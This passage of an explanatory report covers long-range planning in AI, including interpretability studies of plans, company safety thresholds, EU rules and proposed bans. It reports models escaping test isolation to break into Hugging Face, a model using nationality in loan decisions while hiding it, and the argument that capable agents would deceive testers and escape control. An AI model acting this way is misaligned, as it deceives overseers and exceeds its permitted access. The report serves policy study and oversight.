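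The new direction seems sensible, because engineers can describe software much more accurately than a town full of shoppers. But the programme is now less directly concerned with open-ended plans like the shop's, for which guaranteed safety remains a proposal.

### Reading plans and world models

The easiest way to find out what an agent is planning is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can fail even if nobody has trained the agent to hide anything. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. The model still didn't mention nationality openly, but used it in its decisions. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

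Other researchers look for plans in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before writing the line that ended with it.

Some later studies try to distinguish such planning from improvisation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes tests based on cause and effect inside the model. It finds that a model already planned before it was trained to follow instructions, though less effectively than afterward. Some planning therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, before developers train a model to pursue users' goals.

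*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model's internal computations reach depends on the task. Models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use. A plan found in a model's activations may therefore be an option that the model won't choose.

The longest plans in these studies cover whole paragraphs and documents. *ParaScopes* (2025) trained decoders to predict upcoming text from activations, and recovered some information about it even from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The paper warns that a powerful decoder might infer a likely plan when the model has none, much as anybody could guess that a yearly budget report will end with totals. It also warns that when a decoder finds nothing, the model may still have a plan in a form the decoder can't read.

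A model may contain real information about the future that has no effect on what it does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters. At a line break, most had information compatible with a plan, but they still relied on the last word before the break instead. To show that a model uses a plan, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the output changes.

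These methods are a long way from reading a year-long budget. An agent in a shop would keep most of its long-term intentions in written notes, which are easier to read than activations but may leave things out, just as written reasoning does. Its choices are also evidence, since Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover a capable agent's world model from its choices. Such a test might show that the shop agent expected the January bill, so the order wasn't an oversight. It wouldn't show what the agent wanted, because the observer sets the goals in the theorem.

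The agent may also have no plan in March for researchers to read. Training on thousands of simulated years could teach it to choose suppliers with long payment terms simply because that choice tended to come before a high reward. The agent might then change suppliers without planning for November, and even researchers who could read its activations perfectly would find nothing suspicious.

The developer could still detect the problem in simulation by running the same November twice, once with 60 days to pay and once with payment on delivery. If the agent places the loss-making order only when payment is due after 31 December, its decision depends on the reporting date. Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of test when they changed the nationality on loan applications and nothing else. The test works whether the agent is following a plan or only a habit, but the developer has to think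 of changing the payment date.

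## How are companies and governments adapting?

None of the main rules in force in December 2026 forbids developers to build an AI system just because it can plan far ahead. OpenAI's safety rules and the European Union's code of practice both mention this ability, but as something that makes other dangers worse, such as hacking or loss of human control. Some researchers have proposed banning the AI systems most capable of long-range planning. Others want to use the months before a new ability spreads to prepare for it.

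### Company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. It covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI closely tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

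OpenAI's Preparedness Framework once had a single category for autonomy. In 2025 the company split it up. It kept self-improvement among the areas it tracks but moved long-range autonomy to a separate list of abilities it is still learning to assess, because it hadn't yet worked out well enough how that ability would lead to severe harm.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have related thresholds. The table gives both as they stood in 2025:

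| Company and category | What a system must be able to do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, without human direction, that amounts to a severe threat such as a cyberattack | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked area |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (High) | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stricter security |
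| OpenAI, self-improvement (Critical) | Outperform human research scientists, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI research | Do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company | Stronger security and a written case that the company has dealt with misalignment |
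| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Understand its situation and act stealthily enough that it might seriously undermine human control | Automatic monitoring of its written reasoning, among other measures |

Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind's category comes closest to planning itself, because instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal. But an agent could run a shop very well for a year without crossing any of these thresholds.

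Better planning would still make OpenAI's safety framework harder to satisfy. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out tasks on its own. Once a model can plan and act alone for months, OpenAI has to rely on other arguments, such as evidence that the model follows instructions or that monitors would catch it if it didn't.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is five times the pace of 2024, which is also well above the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. A company could therefore speed up its research considerably, and bring long-range planning closer, without having to stop.

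### The first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. By September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

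OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Critics had already noticed that these safeguards were missing, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities.

OpenAI was also dealing with a security breach. During internal hacking tests, its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

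OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

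Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. This complied with the framework only if the new security rules count as the missing safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

The restrictions also shifted computing power to other models more than they reduced its total use. In the week after 7 August, OpenAI cut the chips allocated to training Astra-class models by a further 59% but gave 17% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the cut. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore have little effect on the overall pace of research.

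OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another episode from that summer, in which a model trained to work for long periods failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI's response was sensible but came only after the failures. The company suspended internal access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control before restoring access.

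The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more cautious than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but another company's decision could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

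### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers may comply by following the voluntary code of practice or show in another way that they meet the law.

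An appendix to the code lists long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising among the abilities that can contribute to large-scale risks. The European Commission refers to this entry, and to a separate one on autonomy, in its guidance on AI agents.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess risks before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They identify possible risks, paying particular attention to four, including loss of control, then analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. A developer should therefore ask whether its model's planning makes loss of control more likely. The code doesn't set a limit on planning ability, so each developer decides how much is too much.

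These rules don't apply to most users of AI, such as a shop owner who uses an AI agent. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

A fixed limit on computing power becomes a less accurate guide to capability over time. If training methods become five times as efficient each year, as Thomas Kwa assumed in his forecasting model, a planner that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train this year could be matched next year by an equally capable one that takes 2 × 10²⁴, which would fall below the limit. The Commission can still designate such a model, based partly on its autonomy and use of tools.

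*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by how many actions they carry out in a row on their own, because computing power is a poor guide to risk. This measure is closer to what makes a long-range planner dangerous, but a long series of actions may involve hardly any planning, and a harmful plan may require only two actions.

Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness. According to the law firm BCLP, they are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines work well for sudden accidents, but when the harm comes from a slow plan, much of the damage may be done before anyone recognises that there is something to report.

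Company frameworks have some legal force too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit this law and the EU code. But companies can still set high thresholds in their own frameworks.

### A ban on planners that nobody can test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, proposes a much stricter rule. Under its proposal, developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which prefer the plans they expect to serve their goals better over a long period. Governments should also tightly control the resources needed to build such agents.

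They argue that a capable agent that wants a high reward has a reason to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise correct it or switch it off. Suppose a developer tests whether it would do this. If the agent has no real chance of escaping and realises this, its best plan is to behave well, so the test doesn't show what it would do with a real chance. If it does have a real chance, the test itself is dangerous. We can rely on testing to find serious faults in most products before release, but an agent like this would know when to hide them.

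Two cases from 2026 support part of this argument. OpenAI's long-running model behaved differently in use than it had in tests, which shows that tests can miss important failures. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, which shows that testing can cause harm before a model is released. Neither case shows an agent hiding a long-term plan.

The main practical problem is defining "sufficiently capable" in law. Developers need to be able to tell in advance whether a system will cross the legal threshold, but there is no accepted measure of long-range planning. Cohen and colleagues would require developers to report on such systems and would restrict the resources used to build them, but a limit on computing power would go out of date, as the EU's does.

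A ban on systems designed to plan might miss systems that learn to plan in other ways. Researchers have found signs of planning in language models trained only to predict text. If AI systems learn to plan as they become more capable in general, the ban would have to cover most advanced AI, including useful systems for science and business. A ban only on agents rewarded for long-term results would block fewer useful systems, but people could still build planners around the predictors that safety researchers are studying as separate systems.

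Countries would also have to agree on a ban, because a national ban gives developers a reason to move, and a country that fears its rivals has a reason to let them in. These objections count strongly against passing the proposal as it stands, but they don't address the argument about testing, which gets stronger as agents get better at recognising tests.

### Preparing before an ability spreads

Controls on developers work less well once many people have similar systems. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend also reducing the harm an ability causes once it has spread. They describe measures to avoid harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage, in a cycle that society repeats as it identifies new risks.

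Criminals could use AI agents to run long frauds. For example, an agent might pay a supplier promptly for six months to build trust, then take a large delivery on credit without paying for it. Some measures against this don't require anyone to detect the agent's plan. Governments could help prevent such frauds by requiring every agent that opens a trading account to have an identifiable owner. Suppliers could protect themselves by capping credit for new customers, even those that have always paid on time, and insurance could cover the remaining losses.

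Such preparation takes time, and Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available an adaptation buffer. The first system with a new ability is usually expensive and under its developer's control, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. In the meantime, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner thinks that trying to keep a given ability out of criminals' hands permanently would require more and more intrusive surveillance and still fail.

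By late 2026 the buffer was short. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best public closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer gap for hacking. If a public closed model first showed a new ability on 1 December 2026, these gaps would imply:

| | Three-month gap | Six-to-seven-month gap |
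|---|---|---|
| Downloadable models have the ability by | Early March 2027 | June or early July 2027 |
| Extra warning needed if defences take a year | 9 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Growth in leading agents' time horizon meanwhile, if it doubles every 3.6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2- to 3.8-fold |

The last row shows why defenders who use the newest systems have an advantage. By the time criminals can download an agent with a 40-hour horizon, defenders might have one with a horizon of 70 to 150 hours. A supplier that still uses last year's software doesn't get this advantage.

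To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases or that researchers predict dangerous abilities before any system has them. Prediction matters more when the gap is only three months, because most large organisations can't change their security in that time. Researchers can warn of hacking ability because they can measure it, but long-range planning is harder to predict because they have no comparable test for an agent that can carry out a six-month fraud. Nobody has measured how far downloadable models lag behind at such planning, either.

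Toner expects the approach to help less with systems that escape human control. In that case there may be no buffer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested, before customers, criminals or defenders had access to them.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before many attackers can exploit them. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, the companies that run models, and their users to secure their systems. These requirements are still proposals, and OpenAI would benefit from selling the defensive tools.

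### Measuring automated research

Governments can't prepare for faster progress if they don't know how much research AI is doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They are particularly interested in the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. AI could narrow the gap by checking work, or widen it by producing more work than people can review.

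One simple measure is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, the share is 80%. A rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or that chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several measures together.

The measure most relevant to long-range planning is how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as setting a research agenda or starting a large training run. If companies begin to leave these decisions to AI, that will be evidence that they trust its judgement about distant results, but not proof that the judgement is good, since a company might delegate to keep up with a competitor. Another measure, the rate of defects in AI's work at each level of human review, would help distinguish delegation based on good judgement from delegation driven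 by competition. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

OpenAI has started to publish similar figures. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The figure measures how much agents work, but not who decides what they work on. The company has also called for a law requiring public tracking of progress towards self-improving AI.

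OpenAI's voluntary disclosures go further in some areas. In September, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. These arrangements give outsiders much better evidence than they had a year earlier, but OpenAI could end them.

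### Delays, bills and diplomacy

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a better model. The decision shows that a company will hold back a model that fails its tests, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a year's delay.

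OpenAI has since proposed stronger rules for the whole industry. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

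In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. Any list of precursors has this problem, because to give early warning it must include abilities that appear well before superintelligence, and ordinary products already have some of them. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

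In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries jointly halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI. An agreement would remove the fear that a rival will continue, provided each country can verify that the others have stopped.

In September the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Experts from the two countries had been meeting unofficially since 2019, according to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. After the two presidents met in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking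 an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Acting before the date is clear

The case for acting early depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose a programme of better defences costs £1 billion, takes two years, and would prevent £20 billion of damage if AI systems that can plan far ahead arrived within a few years. The programme is worth starting if the chance of such an early arrival is above 5%. Someone whose median estimate is 2050 might still put the chance that high. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and develop a response, and AI could shorten the time available without speeding up the response.

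The same calculation can count against expensive measures. A pause that cost £10 billion and prevented the same damage would be worthwhile only if the damage had a more than 50% chance of happening. The pause might also fail if developers moved to another country or switched their chips to other models. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. If a government imposes a costly ban and the danger doesn't appear for twenty years, people may be less willing to support the next ban.

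People who agree about when these systems will arrive can still disagree about pausing research, because whether a pause is justified depends just as much on the size of the harm. A small chance of harm doesn't justify a pause if the worst outcome is a wave of fraud. But if the worst outcome is permanent loss of human control, as Cohen and colleagues fear, even a 1% chance could justify large sacrifices, provided the pause would reduce the danger.

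Wide uncertainty about when AI systems will be able to plan far ahead is a poor reason to delay cheap measures that are useful whatever the date, such as incident reports, better security and tracking of automated research. Costly measures can be made conditional. For example, governments could negotiate a pause now that would take effect only if systems reach a specified test result. Somebody first has to design such a test for long-range planning, and a realistic one could take a year to run. A developer or government would have to start a year-long trial before the end of 2026 to have results by the end of 2027.
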